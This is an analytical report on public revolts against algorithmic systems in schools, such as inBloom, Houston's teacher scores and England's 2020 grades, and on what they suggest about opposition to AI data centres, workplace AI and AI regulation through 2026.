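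The boycotters' own children had not lost much. Pizmony-Levy and Green Saraisky (2016), in *Who opts out and why?*, surveyed supporters of opting out of standardized tests nationwide and asked for their two main reasons. According to figures reprinted in *teachers college survey who opts out and why* (Ravitch, 2016), 34 percent named teaching to the test, 30 percent the growing role of corporations in schools and 26 percent the Common Core standards. Education Week reported that half called themselves liberal and 18 percent conservative, and that 56 percent had household incomes of at least $100,000. The survey spread online among activists, so it describes committed activists better than typical families who refused the tests.

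Like the eight winning campaigns, the boycott had a veto point and a fallback. The state's education board could change how schools used the scores, and principals could keep rating teachers by watching them teach. In December 2015 the board suspended the use of the scores in teachers' ratings, and in 2019 the legislature ended the requirement to use them. The boycott therefore won against the rating formula, but the tests continued. In 2016 about 21 percent of pupils again refused to take them, according to Teachers College's *Results from a National Survey on Opting Out of Standardized Tests* (2016).

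The test refusals do not fit the idea that people revolt because they cannot opt out. Families could refuse, and refusing became the protest, even though officials discouraged it and one district warned that schools where more than 5 percent refused could face sanctions (Education Next's *Opt-Out Reflects the Genuine Concerns of Parents*). Refusing worked because the results were only reliable if nearly every pupil took the tests. The state's education chief admitted that the missing pupils had affected the results, and a teacher whose strongest pupils had stayed away would have had good reason to dispute her rating. inBloom's opponents had no similar way to apply pressure and needed a law.

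### Houston's secret teacher scores

Unlike New York's families, Houston's teachers had already lost something. From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated many of them with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. It compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the average for the state, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was:

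index = (teacher's estimated effect on growth) ÷ (standard error)

A teacher with an index below −2 counted as ineffective. If a teacher's pupils grew 3 points less than average, a standard error of 1.6 would give her an index of −1.9, and she would not be rated ineffective. A standard error of 1.4 would give her −2.1, and she would be rated ineffective for the same pupil growth. Growth in test scores made up half of a teacher's overall rating until 2014. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but in each of three years only 20 to 26 percent of them left.

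The teachers' union sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), the federal magistrate judge found that teachers could not check their own scores. SAS treated its calculations as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district, which did not audit the scores. The union's expert had much more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everybody else's scores.

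Smith rejected the union's argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the constitution "allows governments to use blunt tools". He also rejected claims that the system was too vague and treated teachers unequally. He let one claim go to trial, that teachers could not fairly contest scores they were unable to check. Teachers with contracts had a protected interest in their jobs, so the district could not end their employment without giving them a fair chance to answer the evidence.

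The district settled in October 2017. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the union's own account, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test, agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisals, and paid $237,000 in legal costs. The suit was one of more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed around that time, according to Education Week (2017). The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, while the case was pending, but had left open a return to such scores.

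Houston fits the pattern, since the school board and the courts could each stop the system and the district still had classroom observations to rely on. But it also corrects the pattern in two ways. First, visible losses did not bring a quick win, as the teachers lost their jobs at different times over several years. The British governments probably acted quickly because so many people lost something at once. Second, secrecy mattered much more in court than in street protests. It rarely started or decided a revolt elsewhere, but Houston's teachers won their case because of it, after losing on accuracy. A judge can decide whether someone had a chance to reply without first deciding how good the formula is.

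### How institutions responded

Officials facing a revolt tend to reassure people, cite their compliance with the law, delay, concede, blame the software and finally legislate, in roughly that order. No case includes all six steps in that exact order, but New York's dispute over inBloom and England's over grades come close.

inBloom began with reassurance. In April 2013 its spokesperson answered a list of questions from Audrey Watters, who writes about educational technology, and said truthfully that it was not creating a national database. When parents raised privacy, the answers turned to federal law and encryption. Jeff Alderson, the technical architect of New York's version, told Bulger and colleagues that inBloom's staff "always tried to answer an emotionally charged question with a non-emotional technical answer". Another participant recalled them arriving at meetings in black suits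 and sitting at the back with their laptops. Sharren Bates of inBloom was surprised that opponents did not know how much pupil data districts already had to manage by law. She was right about the law, but a parent who has just learned how much data the school holds may well feel more alarmed.

Delay often made things worse. Ofqual told Duong for months that it was refining the details, and so lost the time it had to change the plan. Concessions then came suddenly. Louisiana's superintendent gave up inBloom a day after defending it to his board, and England's ministers gave way two days after Williamson had ruled out a U-turn. An official's firm refusal is therefore poor evidence that a system will survive. The change took a little longer in New York in 2026, where Chancellor Kamar Samuels called AI "the most invasive technology that we've seen" seven weeks after publishing the draft guidance,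 and his department would no longer say whether the final version would appear in June as planned (Chalkbeat).

Officials wrongly blamed software less often than the fame of Boris Johnson's "mutant algorithm" suggests. His remark is the one clear example among these cases, and Taylor answered, in Booth's report, that "the mistakes were made by humans, not machines". Ireland's minister also blamed a line of code, but she was right. Elsewhere the losing side usually blamed the public. inBloom's chief executive complained of misdirected criticism, Cheshire's superintendent complained of misinformation, and Summit's leader complained of nostalgia.

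Many protesters had blamed the software too. *The algorithm will screw you*, a study of 18,239 tweets about the English grades from 12 August to 3 September 2020, found that many of the most popular described the algorithm as causing the harm. One, with nearly 5,800 likes and retweets, said it "caused today's chaos". The researchers collected only tweets that mentioned the algorithm, so the study cannot show how many people blamed ministers without using the word.

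Legislation came at different stages of these disputes. In New York, the education department never gave in on its own, so the concession came through a 2014 law, and hundreds of bills in other states followed. South Korea's ministry first made its textbooks optional, and a new government then changed the law. England held reviews but passed no law about grading formulas.

Several institutions skipped most of the sequence. Ireland's government removed the disputed feature before anyone had received a grade. Australia's education ministers rejected machine marking before a computer had marked any pupil's test. Administrators in Los Angeles announced their ban while parents were waiting to demand one. These decisions caused fairly little disruption because nobody yet depended on the system. Neither the IB nor Texas fully conceded. The IB adjusted some grades without disclosing its formula,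 and Texas defended its essay marking until a court let it publish the ratings.

### How long the wins lasted

Most of the wins have held against the particular product, while the practice behind it has often continued in another form.

| Win | What lasted | What continued or could return |
|---|---|---|
| inBloom, 2014 | The nonprofit closed for good | Districts share pupils' data through other companies |
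| Summit in Cheshire, 2017 | The program did not come back | Other schools went on using it |
| English grades, 2020 | Students kept the higher grades; no formula in 2021 | Ofqual brought grades most of the way back down |
| New York's teacher ratings, 2015 | The legislature confirmed the change in 2019 | The tests |
| Houston's teacher scores, 2017 | No dismissals over scores that teachers cannot check | Scores from a company willing to open its calculations |
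| Machine marking in Australia, 2017 | Human markers | A 2022 white paper thought machine marking "highly likely" |
| AI textbooks in South Korea, 2025 | Schools may ignore them | Publishers are suing; the change may run only to the end of 2027 |
| ChatGPT bans, 2022 and 2023 | About four months in New York; Los Angeles was considering looser rules after eight | Both cities moved towards allowing chatbots |

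The ChatGPT bans were lifted soonest, and they were the only measures in the table that no organized group had asked for. New York's rules on inBloom and teacher ratings have lasted longest, and legislators wrote both into law. A law is harder to undo than a memo, but legislators also tend to act only when opposition is already broad, so a law may reflect a lasting win as well as help cause it.

Neither city has written its 2026 moratorium into law, so officials could reverse either ban. New York's campaigners at least have seats on the group that will advise the city, though.

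## How much a forecaster can learn from these cases

Eight of the 14 disputes compared above ended in a win, but 14 is a small sample, and many of these disputes became known partly because of how they ended. A forecaster using them to predict the next revolt against an AI system has to correct for both problems and judge how closely schools resemble the setting where it might happen.

### A small sample

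Suppose a forecaster has records of nine revolts, six of which won. The obvious estimate for the next one is 6/9, or 67 percent. But after a single revolt that won, the same method would give the next one a 100 percent chance, which is absurd. A common remedy, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record. With w wins in n cases, the chance that the next revolt wins is:

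(w + 1) / (n + 2)

With six wins in nine revolts, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next revolt wins at 7/11, or 64 percent. The rule assumes that the forecaster started with no idea how often revolts win, that every revolt has the same chance of winning and that no revolt affects another. On those assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true chance lies between about 35 and 88 percent. Nine cases are therefore too few to show whether revolts usually lose or nearly always win.

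The real record gives much the same result. Ireland's grades and PowerSchool met no large revolt, and excluding them leaves 12 of the 14 disputes, eight of them wins. Adding one win and one loss gives an estimate of 9/14, again 64 percent, with a range from 39 to 86 percent. The range should be wider, because the revolts affected one another. Scotland's reversal showed English students that a government could give way, New York and Los Angeles acted in the same week, and Leonie Haimson campaigned against inBloom, Summit and New York's chatbots.

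*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines a larger sample of 40 campaigns against algorithms in policing, hiring, health care, benefits, education and other fields. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using 16. The formula gives 25/42, or 60 percent, with a narrower range of roughly 45 to 74. But the researchers didn't intend the sample to be representative. They chose cases partly by how much public information they could find, and they counted a system as abandoned if even one place had dropped it, as with PredPol, a crime-prediction program that dozens of American police departments had used. Both choices probably raised the share of abandoned systems. The 40 also include Britain's exam grades, so this sample overlaps with the smaller one.

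### The campaigns nobody wrote about

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. The researchers looked only for cancellations, which was reasonable for their purpose but makes the list an extreme case of selection, useless for estimating how often campaigns succeed. Laplace's formula, applied to 61 out of 61, would give the next campaign a 98 percent chance. The list does help explain why systems were cancelled. The researchers recorded criticism or protest by civil society groups as a factor in 26 of the 61 cancellations, and officials' own doubts about whether the system worked in 31. Officials drop many systems without a revolt, so anyone who credits protesters with every cancellation will overrate protest.

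Most collections are less extreme, and a forecaster can correct them roughly. Imagine that 45 revolts took place and 15 of them won. Journalists and researchers wrote about 40 percent of the wins but only 10 percent of the losses. The published record would then show six wins and three losses, the same as in the example above, although two-thirds of the revolts had failed. If k is the number of times likelier a win is than a loss to reach the record, the correction is:

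true odds of winning = observed odds ÷ k

Six wins and three losses give odds of 2 to 1. With k = 4, the odds fall to 1 to 2, a win rate of 33 percent.

| k | Corrected odds | Chance that a revolt wins |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Nobody has measured k, and 4 is only an illustration. The true value is probably above 1, meaning that successful revolts are more likely to be recorded than failed ones, because a minister's U-turn is more newsworthy than a failed petition. For small disputes it could be below 1, because schools seldom publicize the apps they drop after complaints. For national disputes it may be close to 1, since the Texas and International Baccalaureate disputes are well documented even though the critics mostly lost.

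### Whether a revolt starts at all

These figures are the chance that a revolt wins once it has begun. The chance that a system meets a revolt at all is usually much smaller. McAdam and Hilary Boudet found one opposition movement in 20 communities that faced risky energy projects, so Laplace's formula gives the next such community a 9 percent chance of producing one. The similar study that counted 10 movements in 20 gives 50 percent. If a movement has a one-in-three chance of winning, the chance that a community produces a winning one is 3 percent by the first study and 17 percent by the second. Both figures are too high for ordinary software, which seldom comes with an official warning.

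Clear injustice does not guarantee resistance either. McAdam describes an experiment that William Gamson and two colleagues published in 1982. They paid 33 groups of people to discuss "community standards" on video. As each session went on, it became obvious that the organizers wanted statements that would help an oil company take a gas station from its owner. Slightly fewer than half the groups resisted. McAdam thinks much of the groups' difficulty in resisting came from having no shared identity beforehand, which a bank's rejected applicants also lack.

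### How AI outside schools differs

| Difference from schools | Effect on the forecast | Where the difference shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Adults usually choose to use AI | Fewer revolts, because people can simply stop | Employers, landlords or benefit offices impose it |
| Private companies buy and run it | Wins are harder, because voters can't remove managers | The company fears losing customers |
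| Nobody can stop it alone | Wins are harder | One building or contract needs one approval |
| Users see a benefit for themselves | Fewer revolts, and more people defend the product | The people who bear the cost are not the users |
| Countries compete over it, including for military power | Wins are harder, because officials fear falling behind | The use has little strategic value |

All five differences lower the forecast. The missing veto point probably matters most, because the school systems that lasted, such as PowerSchool, also lacked one, unlike most of those that fell. Similarly, every street protest among the 40 cases Johnson and colleagues studied opposed a system meant for a particular place, such as the facial recognition a Brooklyn landlord wanted to install in an apartment complex. Critics of tools with scattered users complained online instead.

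Private ownership may lower the forecast less than it first appears to. Owners chose to drop most of the abandoned systems in that study. When users began testing Twitter's picture-cropping tool for racial bias, the company quickly promised to fix it, then stopped using it. Going to court was much slower. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement.

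The effect of rivalry is the most disputed. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison 2023) argues that strategic and commercial pressure does not always decide the outcome. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in April 2023, although Belgium had postponed its own closures and energy prices had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. Harrison's military examples are weaker. He estimates that protest raised the chance of Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons program by only 1 to 15 percentage points, and Sweden already doubted that the weapons were worth their cost. A government that believes its rivals will gain a decisive advantage from AI has a stronger reason to resist protesters than Germany or Sweden had.

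### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

The choice of reference class can determine a forecast. In *The Coming Wave*, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman puts AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which eventually spread whatever governments did. The Ottoman Empire, for example, had no printing press until 1727, but it eventually gave in. Harrison answers that electricity came from individual tinkerers, whereas a few very rich companies are building AI amid international rivalry, and that people fear AI for different reasons. He would compare AI with technologies that had similar backers and aroused similar fears. He also points out that a technology that eventually spreads can still be delayed for a long time, as printing was.

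Genetically modified (GM) crops are one of Harrison's closest comparisons to AI. European opinion turned against them between 1996 and 1999, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease, neither of which involved GM food. By 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new GM crops, and it now grows about 0.05 percent of the world's GM crops. The industry was rich, and Monsanto alone spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of this moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the chance of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 points.

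He studied GM crops at length but spent only two to four hours on most of the other cases, and he has taken part in AI protests. He looked for technologies that society had restrained and where protest might have mattered, so his cases cannot show how often protest works. They are more useful for checking whether the conditions behind the school wins appear elsewhere.

GM crops shared several features with the school cases. Europe's national governments could block them, much as a state legislature could block inBloom, and farmers could go on planting ordinary seed. Americans also came to distrust GM food. Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, reports in The Manila Times (2026) that the share who thought it safe had fallen to 27 percent by 2020, although about 88 percent of scientists surveyed thought so. American farmers kept growing GM crops, so public distrust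 was not enough to keep the crops out of American fields.

Woods thinks the distrust came more from people's view of companies and regulators than from ignorance, and that the same is happening with AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the related point that people must rely on experts to judge the risks of both GM food and AI, much as New York's parents had to take officials' word about inBloom.

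Nuclear power resembles the school cases less closely. Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens decided on a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government reversed with a 2010 law that extended the reactors' lives and promised energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, huge protests and the threat of losing state elections to the Greens led Merkel to return to a phase-out. No school dispute had a trigger like Fukushima. A comparable AI accident, even one in another country, could make every estimate of public resistance based on the school cases too low.

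It is unclear whether protest defeated nuclear power in the United States. *Reason* argues that the antinuclear movement of the 1970s effectively destroyed the civilian industry. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* attributes the industry's decline mainly to poor economics and bad regulation, and less to public fear. If that is right, a famous American victory over a technology was largely a business failure, and inBloom's commercial troubles raise the same doubt about the smaller campaign against it.

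Resistance can also last a long time despite large losses. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries give up billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by rejecting nuclear power. But the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear energy revival fueled by growing embrace by the Left* (2026) reports that liberal Democrats and environmentalists, who once led the protests, now champion reactors, partly because AI needs so much electricity.

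Academic work on the nuclear analogy adds little about protest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four subjects, from the early control of new technology to safety regulation, none of which is public opposition. Hatz's defence of analogies still applies to schools, though. She argues that a comparison can be useful where it fails, because it shows which methods won't carry over. For example, parents' success against inBloom is a poor guide for people who want to remove a program that their employer depends on every day.

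### Predictions that could prove false

In September 2018 the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, recently elected president of the British Science Association, warned that AI was in danger of a major public backlash (Laursen 2018, *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash*). He may well have been right, but his warning is hard to score because it had no date or measure. The predictions below cover democracies in 2027 and 2028.

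| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| If one elected body must approve a data centre and residents organize before it votes, the project will fail more often than contested projects that need no such vote. | Contested projects fail about as often with the vote as without it. |
| If a government uses AI to cut benefits or refuse permits that many people expected, tells at least 100,000 of them in the same week and can still use its old procedure, it will suspend or soften the system within three months. | Two such launches lead to protests but no concession. |
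| No grassroots campaign will make a national government withdraw a leading general-purpose chatbot from adults for more than six months. | One government does so after such a campaign. |
| Campaigns against AI that employers use to hire or monitor staff will win human review or a right of appeal more often than removal. | Most campaigns that win anything get the software removed. |
| Officials will loosen restrictions on AI that they imposed by order sooner than legislatures loosen those they passed as laws. | Laws from 2025 and 2026 loosen at least as fast as orders from the same years. |
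| Without a deadly AI accident or an agreement with China, protest will not lead to a binding halt in the United States on training more powerful models. | Such a halt takes effect without either. |

The prediction about data centres looks the easiest to check. Fortune (2026) reported a March Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant, so there should be plenty of disputes to count. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported a record number of cancellations in the first quarter of the year. But a count of cancellations, like the list of 61 cancelled systems, leaves out the projects that went ahead, and a fair test needs those too.

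The prediction about sudden refusals follows most directly from the British grades of 2020. Its conditions may never arise, since officials who remember that year have good reason to spread out the bad news. The predictions about chatbots and about training more powerful models are both that something will not happen. Such predictions usually hold over two years, so a forecaster will learn little from these two unless they fail.

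## Opposition to AI outside schools compared with the school pattern

The six predictions in the previous section cover 2027 and 2028, so they cannot be confirmed or refuted yet. They can still be tested against events of 2025 and 2026, as if they had been made two years earlier. A miss is more informative than a hit in this test, because anyone writing predictions in late 2026 knows what has just happened and will avoid contradicting it.

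| Prediction, shortened | How it would have fared in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Contested data centres fail more often where an elected body must approve them | Probably right, with at least one conspicuous exception |
| A government that refuses many people at once by AI soon retreats | No clear test |
| No campaign makes a national government withdraw a leading chatbot | Right, as far as is known |
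| Campaigns over AI at work win safeguards more often than removal | Right in one long strike, otherwise thin evidence |
| Officials loosen orders sooner than legislatures loosen laws | Too early to tell |
| Protest brings no binding American halt on training stronger models | Right |

The biggest miss concerns how often revolts start, which none of the six covers. The two studies of communities facing risky energy projects implied that between 3 and 17 percent of such places would produce a winning movement. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 American data centres in the second quarter of 2026, more than half of the large projects that one research group had begun tracking in that period. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a delay is not a win and trackers may notice contested projects first.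 The gap is still very wide, and a forecaster who relied on the older studies would have badly underestimated the opposition.

### Why data centres resemble the school cases

A data centre houses the computers that run AI and other online services. The largest need huge amounts of electricity, and often new power lines and a lot of water. Developers commonly have to ask a town or county to rezone land before they can build, so one elected board can stop a project. If it refuses, the land stays undeveloped and the area misses out on some tax revenue and jobs, but nobody loses a service, because a chatbot can run far from its users. Australia's education ministers were in a similar position over machine marking.

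Residents can also say what they expect to lose. Lorraine McAvoy said that the cost of new infrastructure "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility" (Fortune, 2026). Alex Lundry, who ran an online tracker of local votes on data centres, collects the polling in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). In Texas, 76 percent of voters expected a new data centre nearby to raise their electricity bills. In a national poll by TrueDot.ai, 23 percent named higher bills as their main worry, ahead of harms from AI itself (15 percent), strain on the grid (15 percent) and water use (13 percent). Nobody had yet lost anything comparable to a university place. These are expected losses, like the leaks that inBloom's opponents feared, though a large building next to a housing estate is much easier to picture than a database.

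The benefits of data centres are as hard to describe as inBloom's were. Brent Buchanan, who founded the Republican polling firm Cygnal, ran focus groups in which participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When told that data centres help to run satellite navigation and Netflix, some answered that those already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports these remarks from a discussion Newsweek held a week after the midterm elections.

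Opposition to data centres comes from both parties. In CBS's exit poll, which Lundry cites, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the same Newsweek discussion that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that voted for restrictions. This resembles the alliance against inBloom, but Tea Party members and New York's progressives disliked inBloom for opposite reasons, whereas people in both parties object to higher electricity bills for much the same reasons.

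Opposition to data centres grows the closer they are to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centres nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Some of this local opposition is ordinary reluctance to live beside anything large and noisy, which forecasters should not count as hostility to AI.

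Some of the opposition is about who makes the decisions. In TrueDot's poll, 28 percent said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited data centres. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a data centre, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but in November about 80 percent of voters overturned the rezonings anyway. Parents in New York were similarly angry in 2013 when they learned that the state had already sent student data.

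### How many projects opponents have stopped

Three organizations publish counts, and they count different things.

| Who counts | What the count includes | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | Projects cancelled because of local opposition | 25, up from 6 in 2024 | More than 20 in the first quarter |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed by local opposition | 48, worth $156 billion | 75 in the first quarter ($130 billion), 45 in the second ($68 billion) |
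| Relae | Projects stopped after community pushback | 7 in the third quarter | 16 in the third quarter ($64 billion) |

Heatmap Pro, a research platform, has the strictest definition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports its annual figures, and Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) continues what appears to be the same series into 2026. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes the largest totals because it includes delays. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) called the first quarter a structural shift rather than a temporary spike. The next quarter's total fell by 40 percent in projects and by almost half in value, although Data Center Watch still knew of 843 opposition groups, spread across every state but Hawaii. The drop makes the claim of a structural shift look premature,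 though one lower quarter doesn't prove a decline.

Relae's count, the most recent, covers 16 data center projects cancelled from July to September 2026. Local governments formally refused seven of them and banned four more through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

Data Center Watch's totals probably overstate what protesters achieved. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy that reviewed the group's report, noted that it relied on language models as well as human analysts. Exponent also found that permits and regulatory changes had held up many projects, and that local groups had never opposed several of the large ones listed as blocked. In those cases, the company had withdrawn its proposal and submitted a similar one nearby.

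The dollar figures also need caution because they are the sums developers planned to spend, and developers announce more than they build. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the research firm Sightline Climate found in February that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. It expected that up to half of the world's projects due that year could be late because of shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. A town may sometimes take credit for defeating a project that would have failed anyway, as inBloom might have.

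Relae's breakdown fits the prediction that an elected vote makes failure more likely, since local governments stopped 11 of the 16. But nobody appears to publish the number of contested projects that went ahead, with or without such a vote, so the two failure rates are unknown. There are also clear exceptions, such as Saline, Michigan, where construction of a $16 billion data centre began a few weeks after the town voted against it. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that developers have started to sue over refusals and are already winning. A council's veto is weaker than a legislature's or a minister's because a court can overrule it, a risk England's education secretary did not face when he dropped the grading formula.

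### The votes of November 2026

Lundry counted 47 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026. The side favouring restrictions won 46, with a median of about 77 percent of the vote. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and also finds that this side lost only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. The Harwood question did not use the words "data center". The restricting side averaged 76 percent where the ballot named data centres and 64 percent where it did not.

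The 47 places are not a fair sample of American towns, because opponents collected signatures for some of these measures, and they are most likely to do that where they expect to win. But about three-quarters of voters nationwide told exit pollsters they opposed a data centre in their community, so many other towns would probably have voted the same way.

It is harder to say whether data centres affected who won office, because the answer depends on how pollsters asked.

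| Poll | What voters said about AI or data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | A crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | The positions influenced their vote at all | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | A crucial factor | About 25% |
| TrueDot, whole sample | The most important issue | 3% |
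| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% |

TrueDot split its sample at random, so the gap between the two halves comes from the wording alone. One half had to say how much data centres had mattered, while the other could first say that they had not mattered at all, which many did. OpenAI paid for the poll, which is a reason to check its choice of questions, but a sponsor cannot easily fake the effect of a random split. The second half's lower figures are probably closer to the truth about what decided votes.

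Candidates still treated the issue as important. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. All three states have many data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a pause on new projects. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) cites an analysis by Humans First that found a similar shift. But Republicans lost ground widely in the midterms, so the swing is evidence of a data centre effect only if it was larger than in similar counties without a project.

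There is also evidence against an electoral effect. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the backlash hurt Republicans, but reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Christian Britschgi, who wrote the article and supports building data centres, suggests that Democrats could not stand out by opposing them because candidates of both parties had turned against them. If he is right, the backlash changed what candidates promised more than it changed who won. The promises may matter more in the end, since both winners and losers made them.

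The AI industry's political spending bought little. Leading the Future, a network of political groups whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that AI-funded groups were changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties. After the vote, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans those groups had backed lost. It was a bad year for Republicans, so the money may have made no difference. Similarly, the wealth of Summit's backers did not stop parents in a small town from opposing the platform.

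### Decisions about people

The best-known disputes over AI that rejects job applicants, refuses medical care or cuts benefits have gone to court rather than starting revolts, which suggests that even large, visible losses are not enough to start one. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from the software company Workday and got none of them. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let other applicants over 40 join his age-discrimination case. Workday denies discriminating. Families of patients who died sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used an inaccurate algorithm to stop paying for nursing care. A judge let part of that case continue in February 2025. The company denies that the tool decides coverage.

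Both cases involve named people whose losses anyone can understand, but neither seems to have grown into a mass campaign that made an institution drop its system. As with the PowerSchool breach, the harm reaches people one at a time. Houston's teachers and the disabled people in Idaho whose home care an algorithm had cut also went to court and won without protest marches.

Opposition to AI in policing has come closer to a school revolt, over harms that few people could show they had suffered. Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read number plates and use AI to recognise vehicles. In 2025 several American cities, including Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, stopped using the cameras after objections that federal immigration officers might obtain the records. The fear, as with inBloom, was about where stored records might end up. Each city could make the decision alone and go back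 to policing without the cameras, the two conditions that all the successful school revolts shared.

A visible loss to named people was therefore a better predictor of lawsuits than of revolts. The cases are few, and all of them are known because somebody wrote about them, so they are weak evidence for or against the prediction about mass refusals. No government seems to have used AI to turn down 100,000 people in the same week in 2025 or 2026, and several slower refusals by algorithm would not test that prediction.

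### Workplaces

Americans worry about AI's effect on jobs at least as much as its effect on electricity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, seven in ten respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. CBS News (2026) reported a similar majority in May. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the Newsweek discussion that young union members in Michigan were anxious about careers they had just begun.

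So far that anxiety has produced few campaigns that resemble the school revolts. One likely reason, which Mamo mentioned when discussing rules on AI-related layoffs, is that it is hard to establish when automation caused a job loss. An employer can cut staff for several reasons at once, and employees in different firms lose their jobs months apart, whereas students receive their exam results on the same day.

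Unions can supply the missing organization. Video-game performers in the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI, and ratified a new contract a year later. The contract allows AI copies of performers, but companies must disclose their plans and obtain consent before using them, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. This outcome fits the prediction that workplace opposition will win safeguards rather than removal, and the strong preference for human involvement that Wang and colleagues found among job seekers. One contract is weak support, though, and performers have more bargaining power than most staff because audiences know their voices and faces.

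### State and federal politics

State governments have acted mostly on data centres. Data Center Watch found that 30 statehouses introduced or adopted measures on their siting, electricity or water use in the second quarter of 2026. In November, Democrats won control of Georgia's elected utility regulator for the first time since 1996. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, attributes this to anger over utility bills and reports that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause on construction. Neither had taken office by early December.

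Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) recounts that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI money and won a seat in the state senate. But Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in which rival AI groups had spent heavily. These two opposite results don't establish whether supporting AI regulation helps a candidate.

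The groups funding the two sides also disagree less than they seem to. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office compares Leading the Future with Public First Action, a rival group that has received money from the AI company Anthropic. Both accept some safeguards, particularly for children. They differ most on whether a single federal standard should override state laws, though even their positions on that are not complete opposites.

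Congress has three main proposals on advanced AI, and none is law. The AI policy publication Transformer (2026) describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, when the period covered by the prediction about a halt on training ends.

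The school cases offer little guidance on these bills. Parents in those cases did not have to weigh a child's privacy against a rival country's military power, and the bills come mostly from legislators and safety specialists rather than from people a system had affected. They are not yet grassroots victories, though public hostility to AI may help them.

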